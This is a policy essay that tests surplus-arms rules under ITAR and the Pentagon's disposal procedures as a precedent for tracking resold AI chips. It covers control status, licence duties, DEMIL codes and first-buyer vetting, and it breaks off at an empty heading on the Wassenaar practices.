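# Do export controls survive resale? Surplus defence articles under ITAR as a precedent for used AI chips

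## The two export-control systems and the machines in question

An export control is a rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without government permission. States use such rules chiefly to stop adversaries from getting weapons or the means to make them. The United States has two large export-control systems, one for military items and one for nearly everything else, and both cover second-hand goods. The US military sells or gives away surplus, which is government property that no federal agency needs any more, and some of it stays under the military export rules after it changes hands. AI chips, the processors companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models, came under tighter civilian rules in October 2022. The best-known chip of that year is now four years old, and its owners will soon have to decide what to do with it.

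### The State Department's list and the Commerce Department's list

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) under the Arms Export Control Act. ITAR applies to everything on the US Munitions List, and each entry is called a "defence article". The list's categories usually start with complete items, followed by major systems, parts and components, and technical data. A listed part stays under ITAR even after somebody builds it into an unlisted product, according to *General Policies and Processes* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), the government's continuously updated online text of its rules.

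The Commerce Department handles most other export controls. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and maintains the Commerce Control List. That list includes AI chips and mainly covers dual-use items, which the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) defines as items with both commercial and military uses.

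BIS claims jurisdiction over far more items than those on its Commerce Control List. According to its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, with some exclusions, such as children's painting books. A toaster in an Ohio kitchen is therefore "subject to the EAR", meaning that BIS has authority over it. BIS warns that this status does not in itself create a duty to get a licence. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list, like the toaster, are designated EAR99.

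The two systems are meant to fit together with little overlap. The Commerce Department's BIS does not regulate items that the State Department controls exclusively, but it may regulate items that are not on the Munitions List. An owner who cannot tell which list applies can ask the State Department for a ruling, which is based on the article's form, fit, function and capabilities. Other agencies control some trade outside both systems. As eCFR's *Relation to regulations of other agencies* explains, the Justice Department handles permanent imports of arms, and the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission have their own controls on nuclear goods.

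### Export, re-export, in-country transfer and licence

Suppose a reseller in Texas ships a used server to a firm in Malaysia. That is an **export** because the server leaves the United States. Any method of transport counts, including carrying the server out in a suitcase. If goods pass through one country on the way to another, BIS treats them as an export to the second.

If the Malaysian firm later sends the server to a buyer in Thailand, that is a **re-export**, a shipment from one foreign country to another. American rules apply to the re-export even if the Texan knows nothing about it. This sometimes surprises foreign owners of American goods.

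If the Malaysian firm instead sells the server to a company across the street in Kuala Lumpur, it has made an **in-country transfer**, which BIS defines as a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The firm would also make a transfer if it kept the server but switched it from weather forecasting to weapons design. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) has nearly the same three definitions for defence articles, but it calls the third a "retransfer" and also counts a temporary loan to a third party.

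A shipment from Texas to Ohio is none of these under either system. This matters for surplus because a domestic sale can put a controlled item into private hands before any question of export comes up.

A **licence** is the government's permission for a particular transfer of a controlled item. If the Texan's sale to Malaysia needs one, the Texan applies to BIS and waits for an answer before shipping. The State Department defines a licence as a document bearing the word "license" that permits the export, re-export or retransfer of a specific defence article. Foreign owners can also apply to the State Department for approval to re-export or retransfer the articles they hold.

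The two departments start from opposite defaults. A defence article needs approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls before any export, re-export or retransfer, unless an exemption in the regulations applies. Under the EAR, a licence is needed only where a specific provision requires one, and checking takes several steps. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) tells the owner to begin with the item's classification, the code of its entry on the Commerce Control List. Each entry lists reasons for control, which the owner checks against the destination in a chart of countries, where an X means that a licence is needed. The owner then checks the recipient and the purpose. Even the toaster would usually need a licence if the recipient were on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy. Finally,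 the owner looks for a licence exception, which allows some transfers without an application.

So the next transfer of a defence article nearly always requires a licence, whereas an item under the EAR can cross several borders without needing one and then need one at the next sale.

### AI chips, and how BIS measures them

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), engineers first designed GPUs for graphics and gaming, but they also suit any work that splits into many calculations done at once. Training an AI model is such work. It consists mostly of multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total, an enormous number of times.

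BIS's measure of a chip's power, total processing performance or TPP, counts exactly this operation. eCFR gives the formula under entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the entry for advanced AI chips:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add operations the chip can perform each second. The 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A 16-bit number is more precise than an 8-bit one and takes more work to process, so each operation on it adds more to the score. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together. If it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

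A chip falls under the top tier of the entry once its TPP reaches 4,800. It can reach that figure with 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second (600 × 8) or 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second (300 × 16). The H100, which the American company NVIDIA released in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. That number already counts multiplication and addition separately, so the H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

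A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls into the top tier if it packs its performance into a small enough area of silicon. BIS added this "performance density" test in 2023, after NVIDIA had designed chips for China that fell just under the earlier limits. Designers have continued to aim just below the thresholds. NVIDIA's H20, also made for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the second tier's thresholds of 2,400.

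TPP is a rough measure in some respects. It leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often matters more than calculation speed when a trained model is answering questions. IFP also warns against using TPP to compare chip generations. NVIDIA's newer GB300 scores 60,000 on 4-bit operations but 40,000 on 8-bit ones, and the official figure is the higher of the two whether or not anyone trains models with 4-bit numbers. BIS uses the theoretical peak that the manufacturer advertises, so a second-hand H100 that has run day and night for four years has the same TPP as an unused one.

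Few AI chips work alone. An H100 or H200 (the same processor with more and faster memory) typically sits with seven others in a server, and the eight exchange data over fast direct links. A server of eight H200s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Racks hold the servers, and a large data centre connects thousands of servers into a cluster. In June 2025 the AI company xAI had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer GB200 chips in its Colossus system. In the newer generation, the whole rack is close to a single machine. NVIDIA sells the GB200 in liquid-cooled racks that each link 72 chips. One person with a trolley can take away an older server, but the newer racks need plumbing for their coolant.

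Decommissioning means taking such equipment out of service. The owner may move it to lighter work first, and can later sell the servers whole, remove the chips and memory and sell those, put everything in storage, or have it shredded. Many companies hire a specialist contractor to wipe the drives, test the hardware and resell whatever has a market.

AI chips are likely to have a resale market. IFP finds that recent generations have been used to train the most advanced models for about four years, and expects that period to shorten because NVIDIA now releases a new generation roughly every year. But chips no longer good enough for that training can still earn money. By IFP's figures, a server of A100s, the generation before the H100, rents for about half the price of an H200 server, and a server of the older V100s for about a sixth. The stock that will eventually change hands is also large.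 IFP estimates that owners worldwide had installed about 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s (a variant for China) by the end of 2025.

BIS has changed its chip rules almost every year since 2022, but AI chips have remained under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction throughout. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes the most recent change, a new licensing policy on 13 January 2026. Military demand alone does not make an AI chip a defence article. The rules for surplus arms therefore do not apply directly to used chips and can serve only as a model.

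### The argument from surplus arms

Writers on chip smuggling have so far used precedents other than surplus defence articles. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, drew what it called a direct analogy with Iran and North Korea, which built their nuclear programmes by smuggling dual-use goods (CNAS 2023). CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites China's long record of smuggling American technology, for which penalties have been rare. Both comparisons focus on determined buyers, while the surplus comparison starts with a lawful owner who wants to sell a dangerous item they no longer need. The argument below is an attempt to put the surplus comparison in its most defensible form, not a quotation from an advocate.

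1. Military status attaches to the thing and survives disposal. A defence article that the Pentagon sells as surplus is still a defence article in the buyer's garage, unless somebody has first destroyed or altered it so that it can no longer do its military job.
2. That survival, together with checks on buyers at the point of sale, limits diversion, which is the movement of a controlled item to a person, place or use that the rules bar.
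3. Used AI chips are like surplus arms in the respects that matter.
4. The cost of controlling them in the same way is worth bearing.

The United States should give AI chips a tracked status that follows them from owner to owner until they are destroyed or no longer matter.

The first premise can be settled by reading the regulations. The second is a causal claim, which is hard to establish because it depends on how much surplus would have reached barred buyers without the rules. It also combines the effect of the checks at the sale with that of the lasting legal status. If the checks prevented all the diversion and the legal status prevented none, the precedent would support vetting the buyers of used chips but give little support for tracking the chips afterwards.

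The second premise makes the third less vague. The respects that matter are whatever made control of surplus work, to the extent that it did. Perhaps it worked because the seller is a single government department, or because a missile part is hard to pass off as something else. A chip could be just as dangerous as a missile part and still not be comparable in those respects. The fourth premise depends on weighing costs against benefits, so people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it.

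The first premise also does not support the word "tracked" in the conclusion. An object's legal status determines which rules apply to it, whether or not anyone knows where it is. A gunsight can remain a defence article for thirty years without anyone in the government knowing who has it. So a defender of the argument must either show that the surplus system tracks what it sells or find a separate reason for tracking chips.

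## What survives a sale: legal status, licence duty and the buyer's promises

Suppose the Pentagon sells a surplus gunsight to a collector in Ohio, who later sells it to a neighbour. The gunsight's **control status**, the legal fact that it falls under ITAR, passes to the neighbour even if the bill of sale doesn't mention it, and the two of them cannot agree to remove it.

The **licence duty** is a requirement to get permission for a particular transfer, so it does not pass to the neighbour with the gunsight. The collector needed no licence to sell to the neighbour, and the neighbour will need one only to send the gunsight abroad. Any **contractual promise** the collector made to the Pentagon binds only the collector, because the neighbour signed nothing. Any **official knowledge** of where the gunsight is becomes out of date when the neighbour takes it.

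The first premise of the argument from surplus arms is that military status attaches to the item itself and survives disposal. This premise concerns only control status. The text of the law supports it, though not through any special rule about surplus.

### Why military status outlasts a sale

The State Department designates defence articles by what they are. Under eCFR's *Policy on designating or determining defense articles and services*, an item can qualify if it meets the criteria of an entry on the Munitions List or performs as well as something on the list. Under a note to the policy, the recipient's intended use of the item after export, military or civilian, is not by itself a factor, so a missile fin intended for a museum display is still a defence article.

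Many entries cover parts "specially designed" for a weapon, so the history of a part's design can matter. A part does not count as specially designed if engineers developed it for both listed and unlisted products and can prove this with documents from the time. Ordinary screws, springs and wire do not count either. What later happened to the individual object does not affect these tests. Army ownership does not make something a defence article either, so the sale of an army office chair raises no question of whether controls survive.

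*22 CFR Part 120*, which sets out ITAR's purposes and definitions, has no clause on surplus and none that ends control on sale, so surplus stays under ITAR. Owners cannot remove items from the Munitions List, because only the government can change it. The State Department must give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an item.

An inference from a missing clause is less secure than an express rule, but a court has also ruled on actual surplus. Bing and Patte Sun ran a California company that bought military property from the Pentagon and shipped it to China. In May 1999, customs officers in Norfolk, Virginia, seized containers that held underwater mines, missile fins and wing assemblies for guided bombs. The Pentagon had sold the property as "scrap", and the Suns argued that scrap was exempt. In *United States v. Sun* (2002), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traced the exemption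 to a Commerce Department regulation covering former Munitions List items that had been mangled, crushed or cut beyond restoration. The court observed that the exemption appears in neither the Arms Export Control Act nor ITAR. It assumed, without deciding, that the Suns could rely on the exemption, but upheld their convictions because the government had presented evidence that the items had not been destroyed to that degree.

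The Suns did not base their appeal on a claim that the Pentagon's sale had ended ITAR control, so the court did not rule directly on that point. But the convictions would make no sense if the sale had ended that control. The Pentagon had also told buyers in its sale documents that ITAR still applied.

Controlled status does survive a sale. Any control list that defines items by their characteristics still covers them afterwards, whether the seller is the Pentagon or a factory. Giving AI chips lasting controlled status would therefore not require any rule from surplus law.

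### A military part in a civilian machine

Suppose a farmer buys a surplus thermal camera that is on the Munitions List and bolts it to a crop-spraying drone. The drone is not on the list, but the camera remains a defence article under what export lawyers call the "see-through rule". In October 2020 guidance quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC Issues ITAR Guidance on 'See-Through Rule'*, the State Department said that a component built into a larger system does "not lose its identity". The department added the principle to the text of ITAR in 2022 and presented it as its own interpretation.

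The farmer can fly the drone over Ohio, or sell it there, without a licence. To send it to a buyer in Brazil, the exporter needs the State Department's approval for the camera, however little the camera contributes to the drone's price. If the exporter removed the camera first, the rest would be an ordinary drone that ITAR doesn't cover. Commerce's rules are less strict, since they allow certain amounts of American content in foreign-made goods.

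eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* sets out an ITAR exemption for some re-exports to allies. A foreign manufacturer that has built American components into its own weapon may re-export the weapon to the government of a NATO country, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea without prior approval, but it must notify the State Department within 30 days. The components must have left the United States lawfully. The exemption excludes the largest contracts, certain missile technology and "significant military equipment", ITAR's term for articles with substantial military utility.

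The see-through rule depends on the exporter knowing what is inside the machine. The farmer knows about the camera, but the drone's third owner may not.

### Sales and gifts inside the United States

A sale between two US citizens in Ohio is the simplest case, since ITAR requires no licence for it. Other laws may still apply. A firearm seller, for instance, has to follow the Gun Control Act.

The sale needs no ITAR licence because it takes place in the United States, not because the buyer and seller are American. If the same two Americans lived in Germany and had the gunsight there, their sale would be a retransfer and would need approval. ITAR has an exception for Americans who share technical data with one another inside a foreign country, but it does not cover hardware.

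Now suppose the collector moves to Texas and gives the gunsight to a Brazilian friend who is there on a student visa. This is not an export either. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, only a few transfers of hardware inside the United States count as exports, such as transferring an aircraft, vessel or satellite to a foreign person, or any defence article to an embassy. If the friend held a green card, ITAR would not treat them as a foreign person.

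Giving the friend the repair manual is a "deemed export" if the manual contains technical data, which ITAR distinguishes from basic marketing information. In law, the collector has then exported the data to every country where the friend has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Letting the friend take the gunsight apart could also be a deemed export, because an inspection that reveals technical data counts as releasing it. Although the collector may give the friend the gunsight, ITAR, read literally, requires approval for teaching the friend to use it, since training a foreign person in the use of a defence article is a "defence service".

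Taking the gunsight home is an ordinary export, so it needs a licence unless an exemption applies. The friend cannot get that licence, because only foreign government bodies in the United States and US persons who have registered with the State Department can receive one. The friend owns the gunsight outright but, without an exemption, needs an American applicant's help to take it home lawfully.

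ITAR by itself does little to stop a controlled surplus item from reaching a foreign buyer on American soil, so the Pentagon relies partly on the end-use certificate it asks buyers to sign before the sale.

### Resale between foreign owners

A repair firm in Singapore that has imported a radar part under an American licence must get the State Department's written approval before selling it to a firm in Chile. According to the eCFR, this requirement covers reselling, transferring or disposing of a defence article to any end user, end use or destination other than those on the original licence. The request must include all the documents required for a new export licence, plus the number of the earlier licence, a precise description of the part with its quantity and value, and the identity of the new end user.

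The duty applies even though neither firm is American and the Chilean one may never have dealt with anyone who is. The Federal Register's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2006) records that the State Department added language to ITAR's clause on violations to make clear that it covers re-exports and retransfers between foreign destinations, and attempts at them.

The duty also outlasts the export licence. A licence is valid for four years, after which the exporter can ship nothing more under it, but the part already in Singapore stays under ITAR. The State Department takes a similar view of arms that foreign companies manufacture with American technical data. Akin Gump's *DDTC Publishes New FAQs on Activities by Non-U.S. Persons*, a law firm's summary of the Department's guidance, reports that after a manufacturing agreement expires, the foreign manufacturer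 still needs approval to transfer the product to any foreign person whom the agreement did not authorise.

The Chilean firm would learn of these restrictions from the invoice if the seller followed the rules. An exporter must state on the invoice that the US government controls the items and that the recipient may not resell them without approval. Foreign sellers must include the same statement when they make an approved re-export or retransfer. A seller who skips the approval has reason to omit the warning too, leaving the buyer with a defence article and nothing to show that it is one. That buyer would also struggle to get approval later, because the request must cite the original licence.

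Criminal law partly protects people in this position, since only a wilful violation is a crime. South Carolina Law Review's *United States v. Bishop* describes a Fourth Circuit case about the export of 9mm and AK-47 ammunition to Jordan. The court held that Bishop could be convicted without knowing that the ammunition was on the Munitions List, because anyone of ordinary intelligence would quickly suspect that such a shipment might be unlawful. That reasoning fits ammunition much better than a small radar bracket, which would give an innocent buyer no reason for suspicion. A defence article can therefore keep its status even when no court would convict its holder for passing it on.

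### What the State Department knows

ITAR produces records at particular moments, most of them connected with cross-border trade. Anyone in the business of manufacturing, exporting or temporarily importing defence articles in the United States must register with the State Department, and a single instance of any of these activities counts as being in the business. Brokers must generally register too. These rules do not require someone who only owns a defence article, or sells it to a neighbour, to register.

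An exporter files shipment details electronically at least eight hours before a truck or aircraft leaves, or 24 hours before a ship or train does. A foreign owner who asks to resell an item names the next end user. People who rely on an exemption must record the recipient's name and address, the stated use and the date, but they keep those records themselves. The State Department also vets transactions before and after deciding on a licence, through an end-use monitoring programme called Blue Lantern.

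None of this gives the Department a list of current holders. ITAR requires no new record when one private owner sells a surplus gunsight to another within the United States. If someone smuggles it out, there is no export filing and no licensed transaction for Blue Lantern to check.

Existing records are of little use to a cautious second-hand buyer. The Arms Export Control Act generally requires the Department to keep information from licence applications confidential, although it may publish the countries and the types and quantities of articles. Without registering first, the buyer can ask for a ruling on whether an item is on the Munitions List, and should get a preliminary response within ten working days. The ruling will settle the item's status but not whether an earlier owner exported it lawfully.

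### Promises, and whom they bind

For significant military equipment and classified articles, the State Department will not issue an export licence until it receives a nontransfer and use certificate, Form DSP-83. The American applicant, the foreign consignee (who receives the shipment) and the foreign end user must all sign it. The two foreign parties promise not to re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the equipment outside the named country, or to any other person, without the Department's written approval. The Department may also ask for the form for less sensitive articles. If the end user is private, it may require the government of the destination country to sign as well.

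A buyer's promise to seek approval before reselling adds little legally, because the resale needs approval anyway. The signed promise is useful mainly as evidence. In the Suns' case, the Fourth Circuit cited Patte Sun's signature on two Pentagon end-use certificates as one reason a jury could find that she had acted knowingly. When a foreign government signs, the United States can also complain to that government if the promise is broken.

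Promises matter more when the foreign owner is a government. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act (*Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code) forbids the United States to sell arms to a country that has not agreed to two restrictions. Without the President's consent, the country may not transfer title or possession to anyone other than its own officers, employees or agents, or use the arms for a purpose other than the agreed one. The U.S. Code's *Furnishing of defense articles or related training or other defense service* has a parallel rule for arms that the United States gives as grants.

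The President may consent to a transfer of weapons to another country only if the United States would itself supply them to that country. Transfers of significant defence articles also require either that the current owner agree to demilitarize them first, by destroying or altering them, or that the new recipient promise in writing not to pass them on intact without American consent. A foreign owner that receives such articles intact therefore makes its own promise rather than simply inheriting the previous owner's.

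The President must notify Congress before consenting to any transfer of major defence equipment that originally cost $14 million or more, or $25 million for most transfers among close allies. Congress then has 30 days to block the transfer by joint resolution, or 15 days if the recipient is a close ally. Because the thresholds apply to the original acquisition cost, a forty-year-old fighter jet does not drop below them as its market price falls.

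A government that substantially violates its agreement can lose American credits and, in cases of misuse, further arms sales. Sales agreements made since November 1999 must also preserve the US government's right to verify credible reports of misuse. These measures probably do more to make a foreign government keep its promises than the prospect of a trial in an American court, because a state is hard to put on trial there.

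Private sellers have much less power to restrict resale. The printer company Lexmark sold toner cartridges at about 20 per cent off to customers who signed a contract to use each cartridge once and not to pass it on to anyone but Lexmark. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, got around a microchip that blocked reuse, and refilled and resold them. These companies had no contract with Lexmark, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement.

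In *Impression Products v. Lexmark International* (2017), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Lexmark, holding that a sale, at home or abroad, exhausts the seller's patent rights in the item. Justice Ginsburg dissented only on foreign sales. Lexmark's restrictions might still bind its original customers under contract law, but Lexmark could not use patent law to enforce them against later buyers. Chief Justice Roberts traced the principle to the jurist Edward Coke, who wrote in 1628 that if an owner sells an item but restricts its resale, the restriction is void because it is against trade.

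The opinion also gives the example of a shop that restores and sells used cars (quoted in Association of Research Libraries, 2017). The shop's business would "sputter" if the makers of a car's thousands of parts could keep their rights after the first sale. An exporter under the see-through rule faces roughly the problem that the Court wanted to spare the shop, since a single listed part can hold up the export of the whole machine.

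The two results are compatible because ITAR's restrictions come from public law, not from a right that the seller keeps. ITAR would still cover the gunsight if the collector had bought it from the factory, and the Pentagon could not have lifted the controls by leaving a clause out of the sale contract. The Court worried that restrictions would leave goods with a "legal cloud on title", which the patent-law blogger Rantanen identifies as the reasoning behind the decision. The collector's title has no such cloud, though the law limits where the gunsight may go, much as it limits where the owner of a car may drive.

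Like Lexmark, a chipmaker that forbids resale in its sales contract can enforce the contract against its own customer, but probably not against the firm that buys the chips from that customer. To bind the third owner of a chip, the government would have to regulate the chip itself or make sure every buyer signs a new promise.

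## How the Pentagon sells surplus that stays under control

When the Pentagon sells controlled surplus inside the United States, it investigates the first buyer and gets a signed promise from them, but it generally does neither with the second buyer. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which manages supplies and surplus for the armed forces, handles most of these sales and checks. The Pentagon uses the term **trade security controls** for its checks on who may receive export-controlled property. These cover items on the Munitions List and also those on the Commerce Control List, the legal category that AI chips fall under.

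Suppose an air base in Arizona has fifty used radios that no federal agency needs. This radio model has its own entry on the Commerce Control List. A dealer in Phoenix wants to buy and resell the radios, and one customer will be a repair shop in Utah.

### The code that decides what leaves whole

*Defense Demilitarization* (2022), a Department of Defense manual for all the armed services, requires staff to give every item a demilitarization code, or **DEMIL code**, when the Department buys it or first adds it to the supply system. The code depends on the item's technical characteristics, and a machine's parts get their own codes. Disposal staff use the code, perhaps decades later, to decide whether they may sell the item whole.

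| DEMIL code | Items | Before an ordinary sale in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A | Low-risk items, including some on the Commerce Control List | No destruction and no end-use certificate |
| Q, non-sensitive | Other items on the Commerce Control List | Assessment of the buyer, but no destruction |
| Q, sensitive | Other items on the Commerce Control List | Reduction to scrap |
| B | Military items formerly on the Munitions List (staff no longer give this code to new items) | Reduction to scrap |
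| C | Items on either list with a few critical parts | Removal or destruction of those parts |
| D | Military items on either list | Destruction of the item |
| E and F | Items on either list that are hazardous or need a particular method | Destruction under special instructions |
| G | Ammunition and explosives | Destruction by qualified specialists |
| P | Classified items | Destruction of the classified features and any other sensitive ones |

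To code the radio, a specialist first looks for it in the DLA's tables of military equipment. If the tables recommended a destructive code, the specialist would ask whether the radio contained explosives, then whether it was classified, and so on until a code fitted. This radio is not in the tables but has a specific Commerce entry, so it gets code Q. The DLA and the specialist then mark it as sensitive or non-sensitive based on Commerce's reasons for controlling it.

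If they decide that the radio is non-sensitive, the base in Arizona can release it intact, while an American base in Germany would have to reduce the same model to scrap. A wrong code letter could put a weapon part up for sale, so disposal staff must challenge any code they suspect is wrong.

Under these codes, the Ohio collector probably could not buy the gunsight today. A gunsight on the Munitions List would probably have code D, and the Department would destroy it before selling the remains. Every code for an item now on the Munitions List requires some destruction before an ordinary sale. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Trade Security Controls (TSCs) for Transfers of DoD Personal Property* (2015), the policy behind the procedure, allows authorised exceptions, so the Department may still release a few such items intact.

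Most of the controlled surplus that a private buyer can get whole is therefore on the Commerce list. The first premise of the argument from surplus arms is right about the law, but the Pentagon usually destroys surplus weapons instead of relying on their lasting control status to keep them from barred buyers. It releases controlled items whole only after judging them less sensitive.

The same steps would apply if the Pentagon retired a server full of H100s. The chips have a specific Commerce entry, 3A090, so the specialist would probably assign them code Q. If the DLA then marked them as sensitive, the Department would have to scrap them. If the DLA marked them as non-sensitive, the Department could sell them to a buyer who passed the assessment.

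### What the dealer signs

To bid for the radios, the Phoenix dealer fills in DLA Form 1822, the Defense Logistics Agency's *End-Use Certificate* (2022). The dealer lists the company's officers, with their Social Security numbers and dates of birth, and marks what will happen to the radios. The choices include keeping them for a specific use, reselling them as they are, altering them for resale, and exporting them to named countries. A dealer who already has customers gives their names, addresses and telephone numbers, and one who doesn't can tick a box marking them as "unknown at this time".

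By signing, the dealer accepts duties that continue after the sale. When the dealer resells a radio, the form's information about export law "must be passed to the subsequent purchaser/receiver". Any resale records the dealer has "should be available" if the trade security office asks for them. The government expects the dealer to cooperate with officials who want "to verify the existence and condition" of the property. If the dealer's plans change, even after the radios have left the base, the dealer must ask for an amendment and may not go ahead "without first receiving written approval".

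The form requires the dealer to keep records of resales, but does not specify what the records must contain or how long the dealer must keep them. Whether the dealer needs approval for a resale depends on what the dealer marked on the form at the start. A dealer who marked that the radios would be used for spare parts needs approval before selling one whole. A dealer who marked the customers as unknown agrees to get approval for resales only "if required by the contract/transfer document".

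The certificate can also restrict sales of hardware to foreigners inside the United States, which export law mostly does not treat as exports. A dealer can mark a box stating that the property will not go abroad or to anyone in the United States who is not a citizen or national. The dealer would then need written approval before selling a radio to a Brazilian student in Phoenix. If the box is left blank, the dealer promises only to get any export authorisation the law requires, and the Phoenix sale will often require none.

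### How the DLA assesses a bidder

The Defense Logistics Agency's *Trade Security Controls (TSC) for Transfers of Export-Controlled Department of Defense (DoD)* (2024), an internal instruction in force since July 2024, sets out what happens next. The DLA's trade security office logs the dealer's certificate, checks the paperwork and passes the file to an assessment office under the agency's inspector general. The assessment office looks into the dealer and recommends approval or denial, and the trade security office makes the decision.

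The Pentagon can turn down bidders who are under 21, who refuse to supply evidence that the assessors ask for, or who have been convicted of breaking export law or of a crime that suggests a lack of business integrity, such as embezzlement or tax evasion. People whom the government has barred from exporting or from federal contracts are ineligible.

Under its 2015 policy, the Department of Defense requires the assessment to cover the property's destination, its proposed use, and whether the buyer is suitable to control "the further disposition" of the property. When the buyer is a dealer, the DLA is therefore deciding partly whether to trust that dealer to choose the next owner.

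A first-time bidder may wait up to 60 days for clearance, according to the Defense Logistics Agency's web page for buyers, *Demilitarization (DEMIL) & Trade Security*. Clearance generally lasts five years, but the dealer must file a new certificate for each sale that requires one. A dealer who fails the assessment can appeal in writing to a board, which votes on the case. If the appeal succeeds, the inspector general's office considers whether to audit or investigate the sale afterwards.

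Disposal staff may not hand over the radios or remove them from their records until the dealer has a favourable assessment. If the dealer has declared a plan to export the radios, officials must also check for any export licence before releasing them.

### The first-buyer limit

The dealer now sells ten of the radios to the repair shop in Utah. The Defense Logistics Agency does not assess the shop. For sales in the United States, the agency's 2024 instruction requires an assessment only of the first buyer, the one who takes ownership directly from the Department. But if the Department will share in the proceeds when the first buyer resells the property, the invitation to bid must provide for an assessment of the next buyer too.

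The exception depends on whether the sales contract has a profit-sharing clause, not on how dangerous the item is, so two identical radios could go through different checks. A likely reason is that a Department owed part of the resale price has to know about the resale and has a continuing contract through which to impose conditions. After an ordinary sale, it knows less about any resale and has less contractual power over it.

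The limit is also hard to reconcile with the Department of Defense's parent policy of 2015, which forbids the transfer of listed property "directly or indirectly" to anyone whom the DLA has not found eligible, with exceptions for transfers to other governments and federal agencies. Read literally, "indirectly" could include the repair shop, but the DLA's instruction is narrower for domestic sales. Form 1822 could already accommodate a broader rule, since its section for official use has room to record the clearance of the main purchaser and four "sub-purchasers".

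The shop's radios are still on the Commerce list, and the shop may need a licence to send one abroad. It should know this, because the dealer had to pass on the legal notice. But the shop has signed nothing for the Pentagon, so if it sells a radio to a third owner, it has not promised to pass on the notice, keep records or let an inspector in. The dealer has to inform only the next buyer, but the radio stays controlled for as long as the rules cover radios of that kind.

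The Pentagon still has some influence over resales, because a dealer who wants to keep buying surplus has reason to be careful about customers. The inspector general's office can also investigate after a sale, but it does so "as required", and neither the form nor the instruction sets a schedule of visits to buyers. An investigator tracing a radio could follow the dealer's resale records to the repair shop. Beyond that, the investigator would depend on any records the shop had chosen to keep or had to keep for some other reason.

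If this procedure were applied to AI chips, anyone who bought used servers from a data-centre company would go through a background check and sign a certificate, but later buyers would not. Such a rule might keep some chips from careless or criminal resellers, but it would give the government no record of where the chips were two sales later.

### Property that the Pentagon lends or donates

The Pentagon may transfer dangerous property intact, including items with destructive codes, to federal agencies and certain special programmes. Its demilitarization manual requires that recipients keep track of the property and return it when they no longer need it. State and local governments may not receive title to items with destructive codes.

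The Department can also authorise donations of these items, but only after verifying that the recipient has what the manual calls "positive accountability, control, and end-use monitoring". It must then keep records of the donated items' status. Museums may display a weapon once it has been made safe and unserviceable in a way that preserves its historical value, but they must finish the demilitarization when they dispose of it.

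These arrangements resemble chip tracking much more than the sales do. They depend on a small number of identifiable holders, most of them public bodies, and often on the Pentagon's continued ownership. A firm that buys used servers at auction would own them outright and would want to be free to resell them. Someone who defends the surplus argument and wants chips to have a *tracked* status could cite the loans as a precedent, but would have to explain how to bind thousands of commercial owners to similar duties.

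### Forty-two thousand certificates a year

The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, part of a 2024 filing to renew the government's approval of Form 1822, estimates that there will be 42,000 certificates a year. Each takes the applicant about 20 minutes and an official about 15. At an official wage of $56.52 an hour, federal labour costs $14.13 a certificate, or $593,460 a year. Applicants' time adds $440,720 a year.

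The federal share is 10,500 hours, roughly a year's work for five people. This estimate probably leaves out a lot. It doesn't include software or equipment, and fifteen minutes is little time to investigate a new bidder.

Not all of the 42,000 certificates are for sales of surplus, because the Department also uses the form to vet companies that want sensitive technical data. It expects the Joint Certification Program, which certifies companies for access to such data, to more than double the volume. The figure also doesn't look like a fresh count, because OMB.report's *End Use Certificate* (2019), a copy of an earlier filing, has the same number.

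Even so, checking buyers costs little compared with handling the goods. The Pentagon's disposal operation cost $405 million, for 1,500 people and 90 field offices worldwide (Federal Register, 2015). In the 2014 fiscal year, sales of excess property returned $104 million to the Treasury. The Department redistributed much more, giving military units, federal agencies, state organisations and others property that had originally cost $3.2 billion.

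The clerical cost of vetting the Utah repair shop would be trivial, at $14 a form. The DLA would have more trouble finding out that the dealer had sold the shop anything.

It is unclear how long the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) keeps what it does learn. The Department of Defense gave a period of 25 years after an investigation ends, but *DLA Official Forms*, the agency's current catalogue, gives five years and cites a different records schedule. The shorter period would matter for durable equipment such as radios, which could easily still be working when the DLA deleted the first buyer's file.

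The catalogue also has a newer version of Form 1822, dated March 2026. The rules have otherwise changed little in 2025 and 2026, though the Defense Department now uses the name Department of War. The DLA's page for buyers still links to the 2024 instruction with the first-buyer limit. That instruction will expire in July 2029 unless the agency reissues it.

The same page's entry for a list of "Category A" aircraft gives the date 12 January 2026 next to the title of a disposal manual for hazardous and special property. The date probably belongs to the aircraft list, because the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, a register with entries as late as July 2026, has no revision of that manual volume after December 2022.

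### The Wassenaar practices

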